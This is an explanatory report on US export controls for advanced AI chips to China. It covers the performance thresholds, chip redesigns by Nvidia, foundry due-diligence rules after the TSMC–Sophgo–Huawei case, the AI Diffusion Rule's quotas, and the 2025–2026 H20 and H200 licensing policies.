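| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Outside | License |
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Inside | License |
| H800 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Outside | License |
| L40S | 5,860 | 609 | 9.6 | 64 | Outside | License |
| RTX 4090 | 5,290 | 609 | 8.7 | 64 | Outside | Notification |
| RTX 4090D | 4,710 | 609 | 7.7 | 64 | Outside | Neither |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Outside | Neither |

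The L40S, a data-center card for graphics and AI, shows how much the rule had widened. It lacks the fast connections of the A100 and H100, which was enough to keep it outside 3A090 under the first rule. The second rule has no limit on connection speed, and the L40S exceeds its limits on both TPP and density.

Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the revision, with specifications just below the revised thresholds. It belongs to the same family as the H100 and has the same die size, but it performs only 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 15 percent of the H100's. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 2.9.

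Those two figures keep the H20 out of both paragraphs. Its TPP of 2,368 is well below the 4,800 limit in paragraph .a, and its density is about half the 5.92 needed for the alternative test. Under paragraph .b, its density is high enough for the first test, but its TPP is 32 short of the required 2,400. Its TPP is high enough for the second test, but its density is below the required 3.2. A chip with the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimeters or less would have met the second test and been controlled, since 2,368 ÷ 740 = 3.2, so the H20's large die was part of what made it legal to export.

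A chip of this kind could not be made much faster. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 would stay outside paragraph .b only if its density were below 1.6, which would require more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. The lithography machines used for leading chips can print a single die of only about 858 square millimeters, so a single-die chip had to stay below a TPP of 2,400 to remain outside the paragraph. The H20 reached almost 99 percent of that limit.

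### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

The L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same basic die, and both exceed the total processing performance threshold of 4,800. Exporting the L40S to China requires an ordinary license, but the October 2023 rule let exporters of the RTX 4090 notify BIS instead, because Nvidia sells the L40S for data centers and the RTX 4090 for gaming computers.

A note to 3A090 excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." BIS wanted to prevent its limits from gradually capturing more consumer products as ordinary chips improved. Such improvements had forced earlier administrations to keep raising the limits on computers, but this time BIS left the limits in place and exempted a class of products. Consumer chips at or above 4,800 remain in paragraph .a but qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception.

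The distinction led Nvidia to redesign another chip for China, the RTX 4090D, which it launched in December 2023 with about 11 percent fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090. Its TPP is roughly 4,710, about 2 percent below the limit. A data-center chip with the same density, 7.7, would fall under paragraph .a, but the exclusion for consumer products removes the RTX 4090D from 3A090 altogether. Whether 3A090 covers a chip with these measurements therefore depends on how its maker designs and advertises it.

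This brings the manufacturer's intent into the rule. CSET explains that BIS and lawyers advising exporters look at whether the designer included features meant for data centers, such as a socket for fast connections, and whether public material promotes the chip for that use. Officials can check both before any sale, which is much easier than finding out what a particular customer plans to do, and a customer's lies do not affect the result.

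Customers can install gaming cards in a data center even if the cards are not marketed for that use. The cards are less convenient there but perform the same arithmetic. BIS accepted some of this risk when it chose to exclude consumer products from the controls, and it asked the public how to define the exclusion more precisely. The 4,800 limit restricts the speed of each card a customer can buy this way, but not the number of cards.

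The NAC exception lets officials consider the customer as well. Before exporting an eligible chip to China, a seller must have a written purchase order and notify BIS. The bureau and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or the seller must apply for a license. This is closer to a fast license application than an automatic exemption, and CSET calls it an "expedited license". CSET could not determine what standard officials would use to decide.

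The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (April 2024) corrected and clarified the system. Notifications now had to include the chip's TPP and density, along with a datasheet or other evidence of what it was designed and marketed for. One notification could cover several shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value. The rule also explained when the 25-day clock would stop, for example during a lapse in government funding.

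Another change dealt with Chinese companies abroad. CSET had concluded that the October 2023 text let an exporter send an RTX 4090 to a Vietnamese subsidiary of Baidu, a Chinese technology company, without a license or notification. The corrected rule required notification under the NAC exception for exports to any company with its headquarters or parent in China or another D:5 country, wherever the company was located. It moved transactions that did not need notification into a second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

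The corrections also restored controls that BIS had accidentally dropped in 2023. That year, BIS created new subparagraphs for other products that contain restricted AI chips, including some computers already on the control list, but left out some of the older reasons for controlling those products. As a result, a computer that previously needed a license for almost every country could lose that requirement for many countries because it contained a restricted AI chip. For consumer chips and the weaker data-center chips in paragraph .b, BIS also changed the review policy under certain end-use controls from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

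### Redesign after the revision

Because the limits are published, chip designers can build products that fall below them. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under the interconnect limit, the H20 to stay under the density and TPP limits, and the RTX 4090D to stay under the consumer limit. BIS cannot easily avoid this problem. Secret or flexible limits would make redesign harder, but companies trying to comply need to know in advance which chips require a license.

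The effect of the controls depends on how much performance a designer has to give up. The H800 kept all of the H100's TPP, so 1,000 H800s could in theory do as much arithmetic as 1,000 H100s. Matching that would take about 6,700 H20s. The buyer would need far more servers and connections, and some of the added capacity would sit idle until data arrived. The RTX 4090D had only 11 percent less TPP than the RTX 4090, but it lacked the fast connections of data-center products.

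By this measure, the 2023 revision blocked most legal access to leading training performance. Nvidia could no longer sell its best chip in China by weakening one secondary feature. Fortune (2023) reported in November that the company was warning of a significant decline in its China sales because of the new rules. The revision could not remove the A800s and H800s already in the country, and CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on these stockpiles for a time. It also did nothing by itself to stop buyers from smuggling restricted chips.

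The case is weaker for running models than for training them. When a model generates text, the chip repeatedly fetches large amounts of data from memory, and its arithmetic circuits may sit idle waiting for it. The H20 can exchange about 4 terabytes per second with its memory, compared with about 3.35 for the standard H100 module. It also has the H100's full interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s. Neither version of the rule restricted interconnect bandwidth in a chip with such a low TPP. The H20 was therefore slow by the standards of 3A090 but still very useful for serving a finished model to customers, and in 2025 the government imposed a license requirement on it too.

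BIS said in 2023 that it would review the limits regularly, and CSET reported that the administration expected to update them every year. Such updates let the bureau respond to redesigned chips, but only after it has noticed them, assessed them and written another rule. Nvidia had about a year to sell the A800 before the first revision took effect.

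## The foreign direct product rule and chips made abroad, 2020 to 2026

Nvidia designed the A100, H100 and H20 in the United States, but TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. Chips shipped from Taiwan to China may never enter the United States, so controls that covered only shipments from the United States would miss them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) acknowledges that manufacturers abroad produce many of the chips and computers that the October 2022 rule restricts. BIS controls these products through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to foreign-made items because of the US technology, software or equipment used to make them.

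### How a foreign-made chip comes under US law

The rule has several versions, and each covers a particular combination of products, destinations, users or uses. The first condition is how the item was made. An item meets it if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Chips from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) with only Taiwanese owners and engineers could still meet the condition because of one important machine. BIS considers it extremely challenging to make a chip above the 3A090 limits without any US technology, so the condition excludes few of the chips it wants to control.

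The manufacturer then checks the product scope. The version of the rule for AI chips covers items that meet the performance limits in 3A090 and computers that contain them. Next, the manufacturer checks the destination or party scope, which may be a country, a named company or a kind of factory. Where this scope depends on such facts, the rule applies only if the manufacturer has "knowledge" of them.

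A chip that meets all the conditions is subject to the EAR, but the seller needs a license only if a license requirement also applies to the transaction. In 2025, this distinction left lawmakers unsure whether one of the main controls on foundries was still in force.

### From Huawei to every destination

In 2020 BIS aimed the rule at Huawei, bringing any company that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei under US controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS has also penalized foreign companies for selling goods far simpler than AI chips to Huawei. The German manufacturer Robert Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024 without the required license, as Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports.

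The October 2022 rule added a version for AI chips, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, and another for supercomputers. It also widened an existing version for certain organizations on the Entity List. Later rules extended the approach to more places and products:

| Date | Foreign-made items | Destination or party |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Chips made with US technology | Huawei |
| October 2022 | AI chips and computers above the performance limits | China |
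| October 2023 | The same, under the revised limits | China and more than 40 other countries |
| December 2024 | Certain chipmaking equipment | Certain destinations and 16 listed organizations |
| January 2025 | AI chips and computers above the limits | Worldwide |

The 2023 revision also covered companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

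In December 2024 BIS brought under the EAR some foreign equipment that China might use to make its own chips, because the equipment contained an essential component, such as a chip, that nobody could have produced without US technology. A month later BIS extended these controls to shipments that a supplier knows are going to a factory that makes advanced chips, even if the factory's owner is not on the Entity List.

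The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried to extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. The change covered the foreign direct product rules tied to the list, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List*, and greatly increased the checks exporters had to make. BIS suspended the change in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027.

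The worldwide scope for AI chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally rescinded that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Taiwanese foundry making a 3A090 chip with US tools can therefore assume that the chip is subject to the EAR wherever it is going. To decide whether it needs a license, the foundry still has to know that the chip is a 3A090 chip and look at the destination and the customer.

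### What a foundry has to find out

A chip designer sends the foundry a file describing the circuit. The foundry prints many copies of the circuit on a silicon wafer, which a machine then cuts into dies. A packaging company mounts one or more dies in a protective case, often next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that most AI chips need. The TPP limit applies to this finished chip, which does not yet exist when the foundry ships the wafer.

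The foundry therefore needs to know who really designed the die, who will own the chip and what the packaging company will put in each package. If a designer divided the A100 into four dies, as in the earlier example, each die would fall below every limit in 3A090, but a package containing all four would exceed the TPP limit. The foundry would make the same wafer whether the dies were later packaged separately or together.

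BIS first tried to help foundries by defining a "red flag". From October 2023, a foundry had to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. If it could not resolve its doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons this worked poorly. The red flag gave foundries no guidance on chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, even though such chips could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a die just below that threshold and have another company combine it with other parts. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might be barred by contract from analyzing the customer's design file, and if it was allowed to, it might still struggle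 to work out the chip's performance.

Chinese companies can also stay within the limits without deceiving anyone. The Congressional Research Service reports that some have adjusted products to fall just below the thresholds, as Nvidia and AMD did. It cites ChangXin Memory Technologies, a memory maker that reportedly recalculated its chips' features to get under the October 2022 controls, which defined advanced memory by a nominal feature size of 18 nanometers. BIS later found that the industry's theoretical definition of that size did not match what factories produced, and in January 2025 it lowered the memory-density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter.

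### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The best-known failure involved a false account of who a chip was for. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, its alternatives to Nvidia's processors. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020.

The orders had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a 2026 letter that Sophgo ordered about $500 million in wafers as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. He wrote that Huawei obtained millions of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

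Those quantities are estimates that the committee took from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote more cautiously of "potentially millions" of chips in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). According to both letters, the order was placed through an intermediary.

TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. Moolenaar's letter of August 2026 still described a $1 billion penalty against TSMC as possible. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, or about $1 billion for $500 million in wafers. A fine of that size would give a foundry good reason to question its customers, but it would come long after the dies had reached Huawei.

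In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China cited a later TechInsights finding that critical components of Huawei's flagship chip, the 910C, came from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea as well as TSMC. The committee used this to argue that the chip was not really a Chinese product. The Congressional Research Service, however, reports that some experts say Huawei built Ascend chips in Chinese factories. Both accounts could be true, since Huawei might have used different suppliers for different batches.

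BIS could do little to recover the dies, so it warned people against using the chips. In May 2025 it assessed that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls and said that using them would also be a violation. The EAR generally forbid anyone to use or deal in an item that they know is connected to a violation, so the warning could apply to a data-center operator that had no part in the original orders. It probably matters most to companies that do business in the United States. A Chinese operator that buys only from Huawei has little reason to tell BIS which chips it uses.

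### The presumption of January 2025

BIS responded to cases like Sophgo's with the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. It requires foundries to presume that any logic die made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centers unless the foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption. Foundries know which process they use, so they can tell immediately whether the rule applies. Many of these dies go into ordinary products, and the rule gives companies three ways to show that a die is not a controlled AI chip.

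One way to show that a chip falls outside 3A090.a is a datasheet or similar statement of its TPP and performance density from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS published an initial list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. It also created a temporary category of "authorized" designers for companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that BIS considers low-risk. A company could not qualify if it or its ultimate parent was in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Foundries could accept an authorized designer's figures if they sent BIS quarterly reports of their sales to that designer. They also had to complete a form covering, for example, whether anyone appeared to be overpaying and whether a freight company was listed as the final destination.

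Another way is for the foundry to package the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attest that the finished chip contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third is for a packaging company approved by BIS to make the same attestation. The initial list of 24 approved companies included Amkor, ASE and Samsung.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for those in 2029 or later. The text gives no separate figure for 2028. Under one paragraph of the corrected version that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in February 2025, companies are to presume that a chip is controlled if its transistor count is "below" 30 billion. BIS plainly meant "exceeding", the word used in the preamble to the original rule.

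A company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 90 million, a die of 300 square millimeters counts as 27 billion, which is under the ceiling. A package with two such dies counts as 54 billion. Parts of a real chip are less densely packed, so this method can overstate the total considerably. In borderline cases, the company may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file.

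The transistor count only approximates TPP. A large networking chip might contain 45 billion transistors and do little AI arithmetic, yet a foundry could not use the count to clear it. BIS considered it very unlikely that a chip below the ceiling would turn out to be an advanced AI chip.

### Who does the checking now

BIS said the rule was meant to give foundries the bright-line tests companies had asked for and to place the reporting on the few firms best able to do it. If the aim is to reduce how much anyone has to verify, the rule only partly succeeds.

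The presumption removes one serious weakness. Before 2025, a foundry might believe a customer's false statement, see no red flag and ship the dies. Under the presumption, a foundry cannot rely on a statement from a customer BIS does not trust. Sophgo, a Chinese company, could not have been an authorized designer, so TSMC would have needed more than its datasheet: either a count of the transistors in the finished package or a license for the dies. If Sophgo had asked for loose dies to package wherever it liked, TSMC could not have used a transistor count and would have needed a license. BIS would not have had to prove what TSMC knew about Huawei.

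However, BIS has to do more work before it can trust a designer. Its committee for approving companies considers, among other things, their ownership, record of compliance and ability to prevent diversion, and whether officials need to visit the site. These questions are usually asked about users, but here they are asked about designers before they place an order. The temporary status for authorized designers was due to become much narrower on April 13, 2026. A few days before, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. BIS said this would give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. After the deadline, a designer that has applied can keep its authorized status for only 180 days.

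The rule also applies only to foundries and packaging companies. A distributor that later buys the finished chips does not have to presume anything about them, and it may be able to resell them to a buyer unknown to the foundry. Other controls have to address the smuggling of finished Nvidia chips, because the identity of those chips is already known.

### Objections from industry and allies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, told BIS that parts of the rule required information nobody had yet. If neither the designer's status nor the foundry's own packaging could clear a die, the foundry needed an attestation from the approved packaging company before shipping the wafer. The packaging company had not yet received the wafer, so it could only describe the planned package. The association said this made an accurate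 attestation about the finished chip impossible, and asked BIS to drop the requirement for foundry shipments to approved packaging companies.

This is probably the association's most important objection, because it concerns the evidence the attestation depends on. An honest attestation could become false if the customer changed its packaging plan after delivery. BIS relies on having vetted the packaging company, which would see what it was assembling and could report any change, but the die would already have left the foundry.

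The association's other requests were mostly about chips it considered harmless. It wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, possibly limited to those without high-bandwidth memory. It also wanted one for the shared wafers on which several customers make prototypes. If BIS would not exempt these fully, it suggested a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Foundries' own test chips were a similar problem, because a foundry might have to send them out for packaging and then receive them back.

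The rule for counting transistors also caused disagreement. Designers add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing, to help the factory process the silicon evenly. The association asked BIS to exclude them from the total. In its technical note, BIS tells companies to count both active and passive transistors when they use the design file, but it does not mention dummies by name. The April 2026 rule changed only the deadline, not the counting method.

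BIS had defended the rule's overall design in advance, saying that most of the foundries' revenue came from designers in Taiwan and the countries it considered low-risk, so most business could go ahead without a license. It expected only about 375 additional license applications a year. It refused to approve companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries because they might come under pressure to give foundries false information. In December 2024, BIS responded on the complexity of its rules more generally, saying that controls designed to spare ordinary trade tend to be more complicated than broad ones.

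The association also argued more broadly that US controls were driving foreign customers toward suppliers the controls did not cover. It wanted Washington to act with other governments whose companies supply the industry. The United States had already negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align controls on chipmaking equipment, but the foreign direct product rule lets BIS act without such an agreement. According to Morrison Foerster, allies joined industry in protesting the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS gave up enforcing it. The November 2026 rule confirmed that the quotas were gone, but the United States still claimed worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips.

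### A doubtful license requirement

The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left a gap in the controls on foundries, apparently by accident. Under the presumption, a foundry must treat a die as a 3A090.a chip, but it needs a license only if another provision requires one. For destinations outside the existing country limits, that provision was the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. In her letter of July 2026, Warren argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it effective. A foundry might therefore be able to ship advanced dies without a license to an unvetted intermediary in Singapore or Malaysia, as long as it did not know that the order was for a Chinese customer.

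Moolenaar took a milder view the following month, calling the situation ambiguous and writing that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule. BIS's February 2025 correction gave some support to the view that the rule still applied. In it, BIS said that companies had to comply with the worldwide license requirement for dies under the presumption from January 31, more than three months before it gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But the requirement still depended on a provision that BIS had since said it would not enforce.

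BIS did not clear up the doubt quickly. Its guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed the license requirement for companies with Chinese parents but did not mention the foundry rule. The Miami Herald reported that in June, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to address overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies that ordered custom chips from foundries. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be breaking US rules. Warren replied that this did not answer whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, which was meant to catch front companies before anyone had identified them. Alper reported for Reuters in August that the Commerce Department had not responded when asked about Moolenaar's letter.

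### The narrower rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revisited the foundry rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a measure mainly about remote access to data centers. The measure keeps the presumption but leaves fewer ways to overcome it for designers in places where advanced AI chips require a license. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those places because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there.

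Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects foundries and packaging companies whose customers are neither approved nor authorized designers. Those customers already could not use a datasheet to overcome the presumption, so the change affects the two methods based on packaging and transistor counts. Whether one of these methods remains available now depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. If two designers order dies with the same transistor count from the same foundry, only one may be able to avoid the license process.

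This makes it harder to hide a Chinese buyer behind a company in a third country, provided that the foundry correctly identifies the designer and its parent. It also loses some of the advantage of the original rule, which let a foundry clear a small chip by counting its transistors. A chip from a shell company with false ownership papers can have the same transistor count as one from an honest start-up, and BIS has decided that in some countries the count is not enough to clear either chip.

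Part of the burden falls on companies in allied countries. The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported that the United States had sharply cut back the fast track that chipmakers had used to process orders from designers in third countries through approved packaging companies. The article says the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad. It also reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean packaging firms, several of which BIS had approved in January 2025.

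## Memory limits, quotas and negotiated sales, December 2024 to January 2026

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China because the October 2023 rule was based on a chip's arithmetic speed and silicon area but not on how quickly it fetches data from memory. BIS began to restrict memory in December 2024 and tried to cap the total computing power most countries could buy a month later. By January 2026, after a series of negotiations, BIS was ready to approve chips several times faster than the H20.

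### Why arithmetic speed was not enough

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the simplest design, the chip must read all of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from memory for every token.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The standard H100 module reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can reach 57. Its slower arithmetic hardly matters here, because it needs only half a millisecond for the roughly 140 billion operations each token takes (two per weight), while reading the weights takes more than 17 milliseconds.

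| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Most tokens per second for one user in the example | 48 | 57 |

But companies usually serve many users at once. A chip can use each reading of the weights for a whole batch of users, but it has to do separate arithmetic for each. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100, so a busy service with short conversations would get much more out of an H100. The H20 regains its advantage when conversations are long, because the chip must also store and reread separate data for each one.

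Memory bandwidth matters for training too. Developers now often train a model by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones. Writing those answers is the same memory-heavy work.

BIS first restricted memory as a component in December 2024. The rule that extended US controls to foreign chipmaking equipment also added paragraph .c to ECCN 3A090 to cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A memory stack needs a license for China if its memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A stack that delivers 819 GB/s from about 120 square millimeters, typical of the memory in an H100 or H20, has a density of 6.8. An older stack with 256 GB/s and 92 square millimeters has a density of 2.8, which is also over the limit. BIS said that every stack then in production exceeded the limit. An exception allowed some shipments of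 stacks with a density below 3.3, under conditions meant to prevent diversion.

This control made it harder for Chinese companies such as Huawei to build their own AI chips. A Chinese company needed a license to buy the memory stacks separately but could still buy an H20 containing them, because paragraph .c excludes memory already packaged with a processor.

### Quotas by country and company

The chip thresholds also did not limit how many chips buyers in most of the world could acquire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for the most powerful AI chips, whatever their destination. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and it wanted companies to build those clusters where the risk of diversion or misuse was comparatively low. It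 also cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. The rule introduced a control on the weights of some models as well.

Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were largely exempt from the quotas. China and the other arms-embargoed countries received no allocation. For all other countries, the quotas limited aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all chips delivered. The H100 figures in the table assume a TPP of about 15,800 per chip.

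| Recipient | Limit in aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A country outside the allied group, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A company with "national" approved status, by the end of 2027 | About 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count toward a country's quota, and a government could double its quota by making a security agreement with Washington. The largest cloud companies could apply for "universal" status. Companies with that status could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-allied country. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

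BIS would have had to track the total TPP that all sellers delivered to each of well over a hundred countries, and find out whether the chips stayed there. The allowance for small orders was a weak point because a smuggler could have placed several through different companies. The quotas also ignored memory. An H200, essentially an H100 with more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth, would have used up the same amount of a country's quota as an H100.

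No exporter ever had to apply the quotas. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement. In the meantime, the older controls on particular countries and customers remained, but they set no overall limit on quantity.

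### The H20 license demand and the revenue share

By then BIS had already restricted exports of the H20. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based there. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The filing gave no figures, but the memory threshold was reportedly about 1,400 GB/s, roughly a third of the H20's bandwidth. The government imposed a similar requirement on AMD's MI308.

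Neither the H20's arithmetic speed nor the limits in 3A090 had changed. The government acted by letter, as it had with the A100 in 2022, and cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A letter took effect faster than a new rule would have, but other companies could not look up the new thresholds in the regulations.

Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The final charge was $4.5 billion because the company reused some of the materials. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

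The policy lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses, and in August President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump called the H20 obsolete. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology.

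The revenue share was legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority over dual-use goods, prohibits fees for license applications. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation setting out the payment.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over alleged security risks in the H20, including ways of tracking the chip or shutting it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, which left very little revenue to share.

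Within eight months, the US government allowed sales of the H20, restricted them, and allowed them again for a share of the proceeds, though the chip's specifications had not changed. BIS had a technical reason to restrict the H20, its memory bandwidth, but the government allowed sales again based on a judgment about trade and bargaining.

### The two limits of January 2026

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved customers in China. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its license review policy. Exporters still needed a license, but BIS would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM, or dynamic random access memory, is the working memory of a chip or computer.

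Each chip's TPP is its advertised dense 8-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 8. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. AMD's MI325X performs about 2,615 trillion, which gives 20,920.

| | Limit | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | 15,832 (75% of the limit) | 20,920 (99.6%) |
| Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below 6,500 | 4,800 (74%) | 6,000 (92%) |

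The H200 and the MI325X both qualify, though the MI325X has only 80 points of TPP to spare. Nvidia's next-generation B200 does not qualify, because it has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s. The review policy does not test performance density, even though the H200's is more than three times the 5.92 limit in 3A090.a.

BIS's definition of memory bandwidth covers both high-bandwidth memory inside the package and ordinary graphics memory outside it. A manufacturer must count any traffic with memory as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but the policy sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth. A designer could in principle move some memory to the far side of an interconnect, where its traffic would not count toward the 6,500 limit on DRAM bandwidth. Such memory would usually be slower to reach, and BIS could still refuse the license, since the applicant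 must report interconnect bandwidth.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries and sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement included a 25 percent import tariff on eligible chips. The chips probably have to pass through the United States because taxing them as imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

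### What applicants have to prove

BIS attached nine certifications to the policy. Most of them bear on one of the four facts that may need verifying:

| Fact | What BIS requires | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Specifications, and a test of samples from every shipment | The exporter, then an independent US laboratory |
| Location | A description of the buyer's physical security | The buyer, through the exporter |
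| User | Customer screening, no prohibited parties, and a list of remote users connected with eight jurisdictions | The buyer, through the exporter |
| Use | No military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and limits on passing on models trained on the chips | The exporter and the buyer |

The conditions on US supply and total volume do not concern any of the four. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. It also may not export more to China than 50 percent of the volume it has shipped to US customers.

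The preamble to the rule states this cap in units of the product, but the regulation uses aggregate TPP. The two methods give the same result for identical chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, the cap would be 500,000 chips, or about 7.9 billion TPP. The results could differ if a company sold a slower version in China and BIS treated both versions as the same commodity.

The cap also makes it hard to design a chip specifically for China, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20, because a chip with no US sales would have a quota of zero. But the regulation counts US shipments from a product's launch to the application date, so the quota keeps growing as the product ages.

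The laboratory tests are the strictest of the conditions. The laboratory must be independent and have its headquarters in the United States. It checks processing speed, bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package, and must confirm that none exceeds the figure in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use it until they name another.

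No independent party has to confirm the rest. The rule does not require location-tracking devices or a later count of the chips, although BIS says it will routinely check parts of the certifications using methods it considers appropriate.

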